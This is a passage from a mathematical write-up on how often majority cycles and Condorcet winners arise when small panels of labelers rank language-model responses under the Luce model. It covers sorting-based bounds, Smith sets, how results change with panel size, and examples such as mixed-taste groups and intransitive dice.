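The bound for unequal weights is so weak because it treats every triple as though its weights were as far apart as possible. But if all the weights lie between A and B, most responses must have others close to them in weight. The proof works for any division into separate triples that does not depend on the labelers' rankings, so we can sort the responses by weight and group neighbours into triples.

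Suppose B/A is 10. Sort the responses from heaviest to lightest and split the list into consecutive triples. For each triple, divide the largest weight by the smallest. These ratios multiply to at most 10, because the triples cover separate stretches of the sorted list. If 25 triples had ratios above 1.1, the product would be more than 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8, which is impossible. So at most 24 triples can have weights that differ by more than 10%, however many responses there are.

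In all the other triples, the weights are nearly equal. For three labelers, the exact formula for unequal weights gives a cycle with probability at least 5.52% when the weights are within 10% of each other. The probability is lowest when one response's weight is 10% above the other two, and is then only slightly below the 5.56% for equal weights. Fifty-three such triples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one cycle. Allowing for 24 triples with more widely spread weights brings the total to 77 triples, or 231 responses.

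The same method works for other values of B/A:

| Heaviest weight divided by lightest (B/A) | Responses needed by the general bound | Responses needed after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,944 | 159 |
| 2 | about 124,000 | 180 |
| 10 | about 1.9 billion | 231 |
| 100 | about 1.9 quadrillion | 303 |

All these figures are for three labelers and 95% certainty. Each is a number that is sufficient, so the true number may be lower.

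The same holds for larger panels. If the weights in a triple differ by a factor of at most r, every ranking of the triple has probability at least 1/((1 + 2r)(1 + r)). As r approaches 1, this lower bound approaches 1/6, the probability under impartial culture. A fixed number of labelers can rank a triple in only finitely many ways, so the chance of a cycle also approaches its impartial-culture value. For five labelers and B/A = 2, 246 responses are enough by this argument, while the general bound requires 72 million.

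In general, write p(r) for the smallest chance of a cycle in a triple whose weights differ by a factor of at most r. Then

P(no cycle) ≤ (1 − p(r))^(⌊n/3⌋ − log(B/A)/log r).

The ratio B/A affects only the number subtracted in the exponent, and that number stays fixed as n grows. So for a fixed panel and a long enough list, almost every triple of neighbours forms a cycle about as often as under impartial culture, whatever B/A is. The same argument works for panels of four, with sets of four in place of triples.

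Cycles thus become nearly certain because, as the number of responses grows, many of them have nearly equal weights. If two weights are within 10% of each other, at most 52.4% of the population prefers the heavier response. With majorities this narrow, most members of a small panel will often prefer the lighter one.

Responses can have nearly equal weights even when individual labelers strongly prefer one to another. For example, a short, plain answer and a long, detailed one might have the same weight because half the population strongly prefers the short one and half the long one.

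### Weights without fixed bounds

Crowding is enough to make cycles nearly certain, but they also become nearly certain without it when each response has half the weight of the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). No two of these responses are close in weight, since two-thirds of the population prefers each response to the next. The weights have no positive lower bound, and Theorem 2.3 does not give a fixed exponential rate for them.

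Cycles still become nearly certain. Any three consecutive responses have weights in the ratio 4:2:1, and a triple's chance of forming a cycle depends only on the ratios of its weights. With three labelers, that chance is 2.49% for each consecutive triple. With 119 separate triples, or 357 responses, the chance of at least one cycle is above 95%. The heaviest response then has about 10¹⁰⁷ times the weight of the lightest.

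The same holds for any constant ratio between neighbours, although larger ratios require more responses. If each response has a tenth of the weight of the one before, the chance of a cycle in a consecutive triple is 0.007%, and the calculation requires about 125,000 responses.

Cycles become nearly certain if the average distance between neighbouring responses stays bounded as the number of responses, n, grows. The distance between two responses is the difference between their log-weights, which are the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. If the responses are sorted by weight and split into consecutive triples, and the whole list spans at most Cn for some constant C, then at least half of the triples span no more than about 6C. Otherwise, the distances within the triples would add up to more than the whole list. Each of these narrower triples has at least some fixed chance of forming a cycle,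 and the number of these triples grows with n, so a cycle becomes nearly certain. For a panel of four, the same argument applies to sets of four responses.

The result fails if the gaps grow too quickly. For example, if λᵢ = exp(−i²), the gaps between neighbouring rewards are 3, 5, 7 and so on. About 95% of the population then prefers y₁ to y₂, more than 99% prefers y₂ to y₃, and the majorities keep growing further down the list.

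For three labelers, the exact formula gives a simple upper limit on the chance of a cycle. Call the weights in a triple a, b and c, from largest to smallest. The denominator of the formula is

(a + b + c)³(a + b)(b + c)(c + a),

which is at least a³ × a × b × a, or a⁵b. The numerator is 12a²b²c², so

P(cycle in the triple) ≤ 12bc²/a³.

For the first three responses, this limit is 12e^(−19), or about 7 in 100 million. For y₂, y₃ and y₄ it is 12e^(−29), and each further step down the list divides it by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Triples that skip over responses have even smaller limits. The limits for all the triples in an infinite list still add up to less than 1 in 14 million.

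The chance of any cycle is at most this sum, because three labelers cannot tie, and without ties every longer cycle includes three responses that themselves form a cycle. So with these weights, cycles remain extremely unlikely however many responses there are.

The chance of a cycle is also at least bc²/(18a³), because a + b + c is at most 3a, and the other three sums are at most 2a, 2b and 2a. Together, the upper and lower limits show roughly where the behaviour changes. If both gaps in a triple equal g, the chance of a cycle is between e^(−5g)/18 and 12e^(−5g). If the gap after the i-th response is one-fifth of log i, the chance of a cycle in a consecutive triple is therefore roughly proportional to 1/i. These chances add up to infinity even when we use only separate triples, so a cycle is still nearly certain. If the gaps are any larger multiple of log i, the expected number of cyclic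 triples stays finite.

Steadily widening gaps are unlikely when the responses are sampled from one language model. Suppose the model generates each response independently from the same distribution, and the weight of a response depends only on the response itself. Then we can choose two positive bounds such that some fixed share of the responses has weights between them. As the model generates more responses, the number of responses with weights between these bounds keeps growing.

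The theorem applies to these responses on their own, because removing the other clocks does not change the order in which the rest ring. A cycle among these responses is also a cycle in the full list. Cycles therefore become nearly certain even if a few responses are extremely good or bad.

For example, suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Half the responses then have rewards within about 0.67 of the average, so their weights differ by a factor of at most 3.9. By the sorting argument, 201 responses in this middle group give three labelers at least a 95% chance of a cycle. A sample of a little over 400 responses would usually include 201 from the middle group.

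## How many of the responses do the cycles involve?

A developer who wants the panel's favourite response can ignore a cycle among three poor ones, as long as one good response beats all the others. The more important questions are whether the panel still has such a Condorcet winner and, if not, how many responses are in the top cycle.

### Cycles that leave a winner in place

A panel without ties and without a Condorcet winner must have a cycle. Every response in such a panel loses to some other response, so from any starting point we can keep moving to a response that beats the current one. The list is finite, so this path eventually returns to an earlier response, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle. A panel with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, as in the example from Liu and colleagues, where y₄ beats three responses that form a cycle.

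Four responses contain zero, one or two cyclic triples if no two of them tie. If there is one, the fourth response either beats all three members or loses to all three. If there are two, a cycle also runs through all four responses.

Under impartial culture, when only three of the four responses form a cycle, the fourth is as likely to beat all three as to lose to all three, because reversing every ranking turns one case into the other. Call the probability of each case a, and the probability of a cycle through all four b. Each of the first two cases contains one cyclic triple and a cycle through all four contains two, so the expected number of cyclic triples is 2a + 2b. With three labelers, each of the four triples is cyclic with probability 1/18, so 2a + 2b = 4/18.

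The panel has no winner if three responses form a cycle and all beat the fourth, or if a cycle includes all four. The probability of this is a + b = 1/9, or 11.1%. The chance of any cycle is 17.0%, so about a third of the panels with a cycle still have a winner.

The same argument shows that, for every odd panel, the chance of having no winner doubles between three and four responses. It keeps rising after that:

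| Responses | No winner, 3 labelers (exact) | No winner, 25 labelers (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 47.5% |

The figures for 25 labelers come from simulations that Samuel Merrill published in 1984. They fit the chance that there is no Condorcet winner, though people sometimes quote them as the chance of a cycle. The second figure is close to double the first, as it should be for the chance of no winner. By Kelly's theorem on transitive majorities, the chance of any cycle would be above the 17.0% for three labelers.

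In the table, the chance of a winner falls as responses or labelers are added. Kelly conjectured in 1974 that this always happens under impartial culture. His conjectures remained unproved for much longer than the theorems on transitive majorities, until Kim and Shin (2026) proved them for odd panels in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*. For an odd panel, adding two labelers always lowers the chance of a winner if there are at least three responses, and adding one response always lowers it if there are at least three labelers.

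Their proofs start from an exact formula, which also gives the middle column of the table. Let each labeler give every response a random score between 0 and 1, and suppose that y₁ gets the scores u₁, …, uₘ. A rival scores lower with labeler j with probability uⱼ. Write W(u) for the chance that this happens with more than half of the labelers, so that y₁ beats the rival. Once the scores of y₁ are fixed, its contests with the n − 1 rivals are independent, so it wins them all with probability W(u)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over the scores and counting all n responses gives

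P(winner) = n ∫ W(u)ⁿ⁻¹ du,

where each score runs from 0 to 1.

Under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of responses n grows, even if the number of labelers m also grows and stays far above n⁴ (Pittel, 2025, *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*).

### How fast the winner disappears

In 1968, Garman and Kamien calculated the chance of a Condorcet winner in small elections. They conjectured that, for any fixed number of voters, this chance goes to zero as the number of alternatives, n, grows. In 1971, May proved an upper bound on the chance proportional to n^(−1/2) for any fixed number of voters of three or more. May also found the exact rate for three voters, but nobody knew whether the bound was close to the actual chance for more than three.

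Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, settled this for odd panels under impartial culture. Write ℓ for m/2 rounded up, which is the size of a bare majority when m is odd. The chance of a winner is then close to

C × n^(−(ℓ−1)/ℓ),

where C depends only on the size of the panel. For three labelers C is π^(3/2)/2, or about 2.78, as May had found.

For three labelers, a correction of −2/n makes the approximation accurate even for short lists. It gives 68.0% for ten responses, where the exact figure is 67.6%. For longer lists it gives these values:

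| Responses | Chance of a winner, 3 labelers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% |

The chance of a Condorcet winner therefore falls much more slowly than the chance of a cycle rises. With 68 responses, three labelers have at least a 95% chance of a cycle, but they still have a Condorcet winner about 31% of the time. The chance of a winner falls to 5% only at about 3,000 responses.

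Sauermann also showed that the chance of a winner can be lower than under impartial culture, contrary to a claim by Gehrlein. Suppose each labeler draws one of the n rotations of a single ranking with equal probability. Three labelers then have a winner only if at least two of them draw the same rotation, which has probability (3n − 2)/n². For 100 responses this is 3%, compared with 26% under impartial culture, and no other distribution of rankings gives a lower value.

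In that population, however, the population preference is a cycle. Nearly everyone prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and the last to the first. The Luce model cannot produce such a population.

### Where the exponent comes from

Liu and colleagues extended the rate to the Luce model and to even panels. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the chance of a winner is of order

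n^(1 − m/ℓ),

apart from factors of log n. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the upper bound and Theorem 3.3 the lower one. For odd panels the exponent is the same as Sauermann's. For even panels it is −1.

The exponent comes from the random clocks. Suppose the clock for y₁ rings at about time t for every labeler. If t is small, a given rival's clock rings earlier for one labeler with probability roughly proportional to t, and for all of ℓ particular labelers with probability roughly proportional to t^ℓ. A rival whose clock rings earlier for all ℓ stops y₁ from winning. The expected number of such rivals among n is about n × t^ℓ, so y₁ has a good chance of winning only if t is below about n^(−1/ℓ).

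One labeler's clock for y₁ rings that early with probability about n^(−1/ℓ), and all m clocks do so with probability about n^(−m/ℓ). Any of the n responses could be the winner, and no two can win at once, so the probability that some response wins is n times this, or about n^(1 − m/ℓ).

A winner does not need first place with anyone. It needs a fairly high place with everyone:

| Labelers | ℓ | Chance of a winner | Effect of 100 times as many responses | Typical place of a winner among 10,000 |
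|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | divides it by 10 | top 100 or so |
| 5 | 3 | n^(−2/3) | divides it by about 22 | top 460 or so |
| 7 | 4 | n^(−3/4) | divides it by about 32 | top 1,000 or so |

With an even number of labelers, a response has no majority over a rival if half of them prefer the rival. A Condorcet winner is therefore less likely than with an odd number of labelers, and increasing the number of responses by a factor of 100 divides the chance of a winner by about 100.

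For the lower bound, Liu and colleagues choose a cut-off time so that the expected number of rivals that stop y₁ is at most one half. If all the clocks for y₁ ring before the cut-off, y₁ has at least an even chance of winning.

The upper bound is harder to prove because y₁ could rank low with one labeler and make up for it with the others. Liu and colleagues count the responses that each labeler ranks above y₁. If the product of the ℓ largest counts exceeds about n^(ℓ−1), the corresponding ℓ sets of better-ranked responses almost certainly share a member, which stops y₁ from winning. The product stays smaller only with probability of about n^(−m/ℓ), again up to logarithmic factors, so uneven rankings do not change the rate. With three labelers, for instance, if one ranks y₁ near the middle, both others must rank it very near the top for it to win, which has probability of about n^(−2) instead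 of n^(−3/2).

The upper bound gives the right rate but no usable figures. For three labelers and equal weights, it doesn't fall below 100% until there are about 10³⁰ responses.

### How much do unequal weights help?

The clock argument also gives an estimate for unequal weights, which does not come from Liu and colleagues. With three labelers, a rival of weight λₖ rings before two early times t₁ and t₂ with probability of about λₖ²t₁t₂, and the clock for response i rings very early for all three labelers with a probability proportional to λᵢ³. For long lists with bounded weights, this gives

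P(winner) ≈ 2.78 × (λ₁³ + … + λₙ³)/(λ₁² + … + λₙ²)^(3/2).

With equal weights, the chance of a winner is 2.78/√n, the lowest possible for a given n. If the weights are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10, the chance is about 1.45 times as high. For weights between 1 and 10, a winner is most likely when about 1.7% of the responses have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1. The chance is then about four times as high as with equal weights, so a list with this mix needs about 17 times as many responses as an equally weighted list to have the same chance of a winner.

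When all weights lie between positive constants A and B, no response can remain a strong favourite as the list grows. The proof by Liu and colleagues shows that a response takes first place with probability at most B/(nA + B), which goes to zero as n grows. They call their result surprising and say that a winner becomes unlikely even when people choose one option with high probability and the others have small weights, but the bound rules out that case for long lists.

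Suppose one response has 100 times the weight of each of 9,999 others. In the population, 99% prefer it to any single rival, but a labeler ranks it first only 1% of the time. With a panel of three labelers, it is the Condorcet winner about 29% of the time. With a million responses and the same weights, that chance is below 0.3%.

The favourite keeps its 29% chance as the list grows only if its weight grows in proportion to √n. Such growth may be realistic for a question with one correct answer, if nearly everyone ranks the correct response first however many wrong ones there are. The theorem does not cover such a question.

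If the weights are drawn at random from a distribution, there can still be a winner even though cycles become nearly certain. Suppose the share of responses with a weight above x falls like 1/x. The heaviest of n responses then typically has a weight of order n, far more than √n, and with three labelers the chance of a winner does not go to zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance does go to zero, but for very long lists it is about 12.5/√n, or 4.5 times its value with equal weights.

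Liu and colleagues also checked the rate by simulating panels of three to six labelers, with a million runs per setting. They gave y₁ a weight between 1 and 1.65 and every other response a weight of 1, and counted how often y₁ won. The chance that a given response wins should fall like n^(−m/ℓ), without the extra factor of n, and their estimates follow this closely.

The test is narrow because the number of responses rises only from 100 to 300 for the smaller panels and from 200 to 400 for the larger ones. Even when y₁ has its highest weight, only 62% of the population prefers it to any given rival.

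### When some labelers do not follow the model

Corollary 3.8 allows k of the m labelers to rank the responses in any way, even by coordinating with each other, as long as their rankings are independent of the remaining labelers' rankings. Those remaining labelers follow the Luce model with bounded weights. If k is less than m − ℓ, the probability of a winner still goes to zero.

Liu and colleagues describe the condition as more than half of the labelers following the Luce model, but for odd panels it is stricter. All three labelers must follow the model in a panel of three, at least four in a panel of five, and at least five in a panel of seven. Exceptions also slow the guaranteed rate, from n^(−2/3) to n^(−1/3) with one exception among five labelers, and from n^(−3/4) to n^(−1/4) with two among seven.

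At least with equal weights, these limits come from the method of proof. If all labelers but one rank at random and treat every response alike, relabelling the responses can turn the remaining labeler's ranking into any other without changing the probabilities for the rest of the panel. So even in a panel of three, the chance of a winner is the same as if that labeler also ranked at random.

A majority of exceptional labelers can save it, of course. If two out of three share a ranking, their first choice wins.

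### One cycle through every response

Even when there is no winner, the cycle at the top may contain only three responses, which beat one another in a circle and each beat all the rest. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, the responses divide in exactly one way into ordered tiers, with every response in a higher tier beating every response in a lower one. Each tier is either a single response or a group of three or more with a cycle running through all its members.

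The top tier is the *Smith set*, the smallest nonempty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. If the Smith set contains all n responses, a single cycle includes them all.

Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, worked out how large the Smith set usually is for a fixed odd panel. Kaizhao Liu is also an author of the main paper, which had conjectured several of the results. Under impartial culture, the Smith set contains every response with probability

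1 − Θ(n^(−(ℓ−1)/ℓ)),

where Θ means that the shortfall from 1 stays between two fixed multiples of the expression in brackets. The shortfall therefore shrinks at the same rate as the chance of a winner.

Small Smith sets with more than one member are much rarer. For any fixed size s of three or more, the probability of a Smith set of that size is of order n^(−s(ℓ−1)/ℓ). With three labelers, this is n^(−3/2) for a Smith set of three and n^(−2) for a Smith set of four. A Smith set containing a fixed fraction of the responses, such as half, is exponentially unlikely. So when a long list has no winner, the cycle at the top almost always includes nearly all the responses.

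The main exceptions to a cycle through every response are a Condorcet winner, which beats every other response, and a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other. These are equally likely under impartial culture because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. With three labelers and n responses, the Smith set therefore misses at least one response with probability about 5.57/√n. With 10,000 responses, a single cycle includes every response about 94.5% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 12,000 responses.

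Colin Bell had proved a similar result in 1981 for elections with many voters. According to Berchenko and Liu, he showed that under impartial culture, a cycle through all the alternatives becomes nearly certain as their number grows. The normal approximation used for large electorates fails for a panel of three or five, so Berchenko and Liu needed different methods, and they also obtained rates.

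These results do not cover unequal Luce weights, and their rate cannot hold for every set of bounded weights. The Luce model treats the top and the bottom of a ranking differently. A response's chance of being ranked near the top is roughly proportional to its weight. By the time the bottom places are filled, nearly all the heavy responses have been ranked, so a light one is likely to be among the last.

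Take three labelers and one response of weight 1 among n others of weight 10. A rival's clock is still silent at time t with probability e^(−10t), and it is silent for two particular labelers with probability e^(−20t). The light response loses to every rival if its own clocks stay silent until n × e^(−20t) is small, which happens at around t = (log n)/20. All three of its clocks stay silent that long with probability

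e^(−3(log n)/20) = n^(−0.15).

This falls far more slowly than n^(−1/2). With 1,000 rivals, the light response loses to all of them about 60% of the time. In those cases the Smith set excludes it but can still contain every other response.

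## What happens to the cycles when the number of labelers grows?

If the weights are all different and lie between fixed positive bounds, the chance of a cycle goes to 0 as the number of labelers m goes to infinity while the list of responses stays fixed. The chance goes to 1 if the number of responses n goes to infinity instead, with a fixed panel of three or more labelers. A developer has a finite number of both, so the practical question is how many labelers are needed to make cycles unlikely for a list of a given length.

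### More labelers for the same responses

In the Luce model, a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) of the population prefers yᵢ to yⱼ. By the law of large numbers, the panel's share approaches this figure as the panel grows. If yᵢ has the larger weight, the population's share is above one half, so a majority of a large enough panel almost certainly prefers yᵢ too. A fixed list of responses has a fixed number of pairs, so with a large enough panel, the majority almost certainly prefers the response with the larger weight in every pair, and the majorities cannot form a cycle.

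Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent votes strays from its expected value, shows how fast this happens. If a share 1/2 + δ of the population prefers the heavier response in a pair, the chance that this response fails to win a majority of the panel is at most e^(−2mδ²). The chance of at least one such failure is no more than the sum over all the pairs, so

P(cycle) ≤ n(n−1)/2 × e^(−2mδ²),

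where δ now belongs to the most closely matched pair. If that pair has weights λᵢ > λⱼ, then δ = (λᵢ − λⱼ)/(2(λᵢ + λⱼ)).

If ten responses each have 1.5 times the weight of the next, then 60% of the population prefers each response to the next, so δ is 0.1. There are 45 pairs, so the bound is 45e^(−0.02m), which falls below 5% at 341 labelers. This bound treats every pair as being as close as neighbours in the list. Using the actual δ for each pair reduces the number of labelers to 260.

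Even 260 labelers are more than needed to remove the cycles, because most mistakes do not create one. If the panel reverses two neighbours and gets everything else right, its majorities still form an order from best to worst. In a cycle of three, either the response with the lowest weight beats the one with the highest, or the panel reverses both of the other pairs. Each of these is much less likely than a single reversal of neighbours. Bounding their probabilities separately shows that about 90 labelers are enough to keep the chance of a cycle below 5%.

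In samples of real voters, too, cycles can be rare even when the majority order is often wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues drew repeated random samples from national election surveys, each with three candidates or parties. Samples of 20 people from the 1996 American survey had cyclic majorities less than 1% of the time, but they matched the full survey's majority order only 58% of the time. The 1976 German survey was much more closely divided. Samples of three people had a cycle 2% of the time and the right order only 11% of the time. With 2,000 people, cycles almost never occurred, but the sample still had the wrong winner about 19% of the time.

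Cycles also disappear in other models with a shared order. The Mallows model has one reference ranking, and a ranking's probability falls by a constant factor for each swap of neighbours needed to turn it into the reference. As the electorate grows, the probability that the candidate at the top of the reference ranking wins tends to 1. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, call this limit trivial and instead study how quickly the probability approaches it.

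### Responses that tie in the population

With a very large panel, cycles can survive only among three or more responses with exactly the same weight, so they disappear even if some pairs of responses have equal weights. The panel agrees with the population on every pair that does not tie, so each response in a cycle must have at least as much weight as the next. Since the cycle returns to its first response, all the weights in it must be equal.

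When three responses have the same weight, the chance of a cycle rises with the number of labelers, from 5.56% for three labelers toward Guilbaud's limit of 8.77% for large odd panels.

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, give a formula that explains the number. It applies to any population in which all three pairs tie. If everyone has a strict ranking, we can write it in terms of the shares q₁, q₂ and q₃ of people who put each response in the middle:

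P(cycle) → 1/4 − [arcsin(1 − 2q₁) + arcsin(1 − 2q₂) + arcsin(1 − 2q₃)]/(2π).

The quantity 1 − 2q₁ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, one on y₁ against y₂ and the other on y₁ against y₃. A person who ranks y₁ first or last votes the same way on both, and a person who ranks it in the middle votes for it once and against it once. Under impartial culture, a third of the population ranks each response in the middle, so the limit is 1/4 − 3 arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 8.77%. If there is a response that nobody ranks in the middle, the limit is zero.

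The three shares always add up to 1, and the formula is largest when they are equal. Tsetlin and colleagues use this as the main step in their proof that, with three candidates and an infinitely large sample, cycles are most likely under impartial culture. The theorem requires the population's own majority preferences to be transitive when a tie counts as a preference both ways. It also allows voters who are indifferent between candidates.

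The result can fail for a panel of limited size. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half the people rank y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ and the rest divide equally between y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁ and y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. About three-quarters prefer y₁ to y₂, about three-quarters prefer y₂ to y₃, and a bare majority prefers y₁ to y₃. The population has no cycle, but a panel forms one whenever its majority prefers y₃ to y₁ and agrees with the population on the other two pairs. A moderately large panel does this almost half the time. The cycle disappears only when the panel is large enough to detect the narrow majority.

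Three labelers form a cycle about 18.75% of the time in this example, and no population can raise their chance above 2/9, because each of them must hold a different rotation. Tsetlin and colleagues' claim that some population brings the chance close to one half for any given sample size is therefore not true of very small samples. Still, 18.75% is more than three times the chance under impartial culture. The maximum of 1/18 for three labelers applies to the Luce model, not to populations in general.

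### Small departures from a tie

The limit of 8.77% depends on exact ties. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001) showed that with three options, a slight but systematic departure from impartial culture can make the probability of a cycle approach 0 or 1 as the number of voters grows.

List sorts the six rankings into three pairs, each made up of a ranking and its reverse, such as y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ and y₃ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₁. Two people who hold opposite rankings cancel out in every majority vote, so only the surplus of one ranking over its reverse matters. There is a cycle exactly when all three surpluses favour rotations of the same order and each surplus is smaller than the other two combined. If the population clearly passes or clearly fails this test, a large enough sample does the same, so the chance of a cycle goes to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

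For example, suppose each of the three rotations of y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ is one percentage point more common than under impartial culture and each of the other rankings is one point less common. Then 51% of the population prefers y₁ to y₂, 51% prefers y₂ to y₃, and 51% prefers y₃ to y₁. A panel of 10,000 labelers has each of these majorities about 98% of the time, so it has a cycle at least 93% of the time.

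List thinks that departures from equally likely rankings more typically make the probability of a cycle go to 0 than to 1, partly because the condition for 0 is less demanding and partly because observers rarely find cycles in real votes. Under the Luce model, unequal weights can never make this probability go to 1, because the population's order is always transitive.

### When both numbers grow

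Liu and colleagues keep the number of labelers fixed and leave open what happens when the numbers of labelers and responses both go to infinity. Their Theorem 2.2 already gives the answer for cycles under impartial culture. Its constants do not depend on the number of labelers, so cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, however fast the number of labelers grows with it.

For unequal weights, their Theorem 2.3 covers only panels that grow very slowly with the number of responses n. The panel size m appears as an exponent in the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a cycle, so the bound goes to 1 only if m stays below about log n divided by log(6B²/A²). If the heaviest response has twice the weight of the lightest, then even with a million responses the bound is nearly 100% for three labelers but only about 4% for five.

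Later work has not closed this gap. Berchenko and Liu again keep the number of labelers fixed and assume impartial culture. Pittel lets the numbers of labelers and responses both grow, but studies only Condorcet winners under impartial culture, and asks whether the condition that m is much larger than n⁴ can be relaxed.

A heuristic calculation, using a normal approximation for the panel's votes, suggests where the cycles disappear under the Luce model. If two rewards (the logarithms of the weights) differ by a small amount g, about 1/2 + g/4 of the population prefers the better response. The share in a panel of m labelers varies around this figure with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). The panel therefore can't reliably tell two responses apart when their rewards differ by less than about 2/√m.

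Suppose first that the rewards of the n responses are evenly spaced over a fixed range. Neighbouring rewards then differ by an amount of order 1/n, and a panel of m labelers can separate them only if m is at least of order n². There are about n neighbouring triples, and removing the cycles from all of them at once raises the number of labelers needed to order n² log n.

No other arrangement within the same range can avoid cycles much better. If n responses lie within a fixed range, at least half of the consecutive triples span no more than a fixed multiple of 1/n. As long as the number of labelers m is at most of order n², each of these triples has at least a fixed positive chance of forming a cycle, so a long list of responses almost certainly contains one.

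If the rewards are drawn independently at random from a fixed range, some of them fall much closer together. The expected number of triples that fit within a short distance s is of order n³s². This reaches 1 when s is about n^(−3/2), which is therefore the typical span of the closest triple. The panel can separate these three rewards only if 2/√m is smaller than n^(−3/2), which requires m to be of order n³.

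For rewards spread uniformly over a range of length L, the same approximation gives a formula:

expected number of cyclic triples ≈ n³/(3mL²).

Doubling the number of labelers only halves this number. When the weights are fixed and well separated, the chance of a cycle instead falls exponentially. The difference arises because a list occasionally contains three almost equal rewards, and even a very large panel can then produce a cycle.

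Getting every pair in the right order is harder still. The closest of n random pairs of rewards would be about 1/n apart, but the list has about n²/2 pairs, so its closest pair is typically about n^(−2) apart. Separating that pair takes of order n⁴ labelers. The estimates for 100 responses, with the heaviest possible weight ten times the lightest, are:

| How the 100 rewards are placed | Labelers needed to avoid cycles | Labelers needed to get every pair right |
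|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | about 20,000 | about 80,000 |
| Drawn at random | about 1.2 million | about 4.7 billion |

At each of these sizes, the expected number of cyclic triples or of wrong pairs is 0.05, so the chance of any is at most about 5%. With random rewards, a panel of 1.2 million labelers would usually avoid cycles but would still put about three pairs in the wrong order.

No developer could ask even 20,000 people to rank 100 responses to one prompt. So if labelers share one set of Luce weights, adding labelers is a practical way to remove cycles only when the list is short or the responses clearly differ in quality.

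### Cycles that more labelers cannot remove

If the population has a cycle, adding labelers makes the cycle more likely to appear. Whether the population can have a cycle depends on how the labelers' random scores arise.

A majority cycle cannot occur if the scores are independent and their distributions differ only by a shift. Suppose a labeler gives response yᵢ the score μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is fixed and the noise terms εᵢ are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ when ε₂ − ε₁ is less than μ₁ − μ₂. Swapping the two noise terms changes the sign of ε₂ − ε₁ but not its distribution, so the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. If μ₁ ≤ μ₂, then at most half of the population prefers y₁, so a strict majority for y₁ requires μ₁ > μ₂. A cycle through y₁, y₂ and y₃ would then require μ₁ > μ₂ > μ₃ > μ₁, which is impossible.

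This argument covers the Luce model, where the noise is Gumbel, and the standard model with normal noise. It also works when some responses have noisier scores than others, as long as the noise terms are independent and each is symmetric around zero, because the difference between two such terms is also symmetric around zero. A population can have a cycle only if something else varies. The labelers may have different tastes, or the responses' scores may have different, asymmetric distributions.

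#### Groups with different tastes

Suppose the population consists of three equally large groups, and each group follows a Luce model with its own weights:

| Group | Weight of y₁ | Weight of y₂ | Weight of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

In the three groups, the shares that prefer y₁ to y₂ are 9/12, 1/10 and 3/4. Their average is 53.3%, so a majority of the population prefers y₁ to y₂. Because the weights rotate, 53.3% also prefer y₂ to y₃, and 53.3% prefer y₃ to y₁.

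The cycle occurs even though every response has the same average reward across the groups, because widening a reward gap has a diminishing effect on the probabilities. In groups 1 and 3, y₁ has three times the weight of y₂, which raises support for y₁ from 50% to 75%. In group 2, y₂ has nine times the weight of y₁. This reward gap is twice as large, but it lowers support for y₁ by only 40 points, from 50% to 10%. The two gains of 25 points add up to 50, which outweighs the loss.

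The majorities in the cycle are smaller when labelers' preferences are weaker. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 in the same rotation give majorities of 51.1%, while weights of 100, 10 and 1 give 60.9%.

This population is an example of List's second case. Each rotation of y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ has a share of 1/5, and the other three rankings have 2/15 each. A panel of three drawn from it forms a cycle 6.2% of the time, hardly more than the 5.6% under impartial culture. With 2,000 people, the chance is above 99%. So a cycle in a small panel is very weak evidence about whether the population has one.

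The population is also a random-utility model, since each labeler still ranks the responses by random scores. But when we draw a labeler from the whole population, the scores are no longer independent, because knowing how much someone likes one response helps us guess which group they belong to. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by giving every labeler the same weights.

#### Intransitive dice

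Cycles in the population are possible even when the scores are independent and all labelers draw them in the same way. Give each response a three-sided die, and let every labeler roll all three dice and rank the responses from the highest number to the lowest:

| Response | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| y₁ | 2, 4, 9 |
| y₂ | 1, 6, 8 |
| y₃ | 3, 5, 7 |

The scores for y₁ and y₂ have nine equally likely combinations, and y₁ scores higher in five of them, once with a 2, once with a 4 and three times with a 9. So 5/9 of the population, or 55.6%, prefers y₁ to y₂. The same count gives 5/9 for y₂ over y₃ and 5/9 for y₃ over y₁. Every labeler still has an ordinary ranking, and all three dice average 5.

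*Intransitive Dice* (2013) reported that intransitive sets of three are quite common among random dice with many sides. In *The Intransitive Dice Kernel* (2023), Sah and Sawhney proved that, in one standard model of random dice, the chance that three dice form a cycle tends to 1/4 as the number of sides grows. In that model, the faces of a k-sided die are whole numbers from 1 to k, and every die has the same average.

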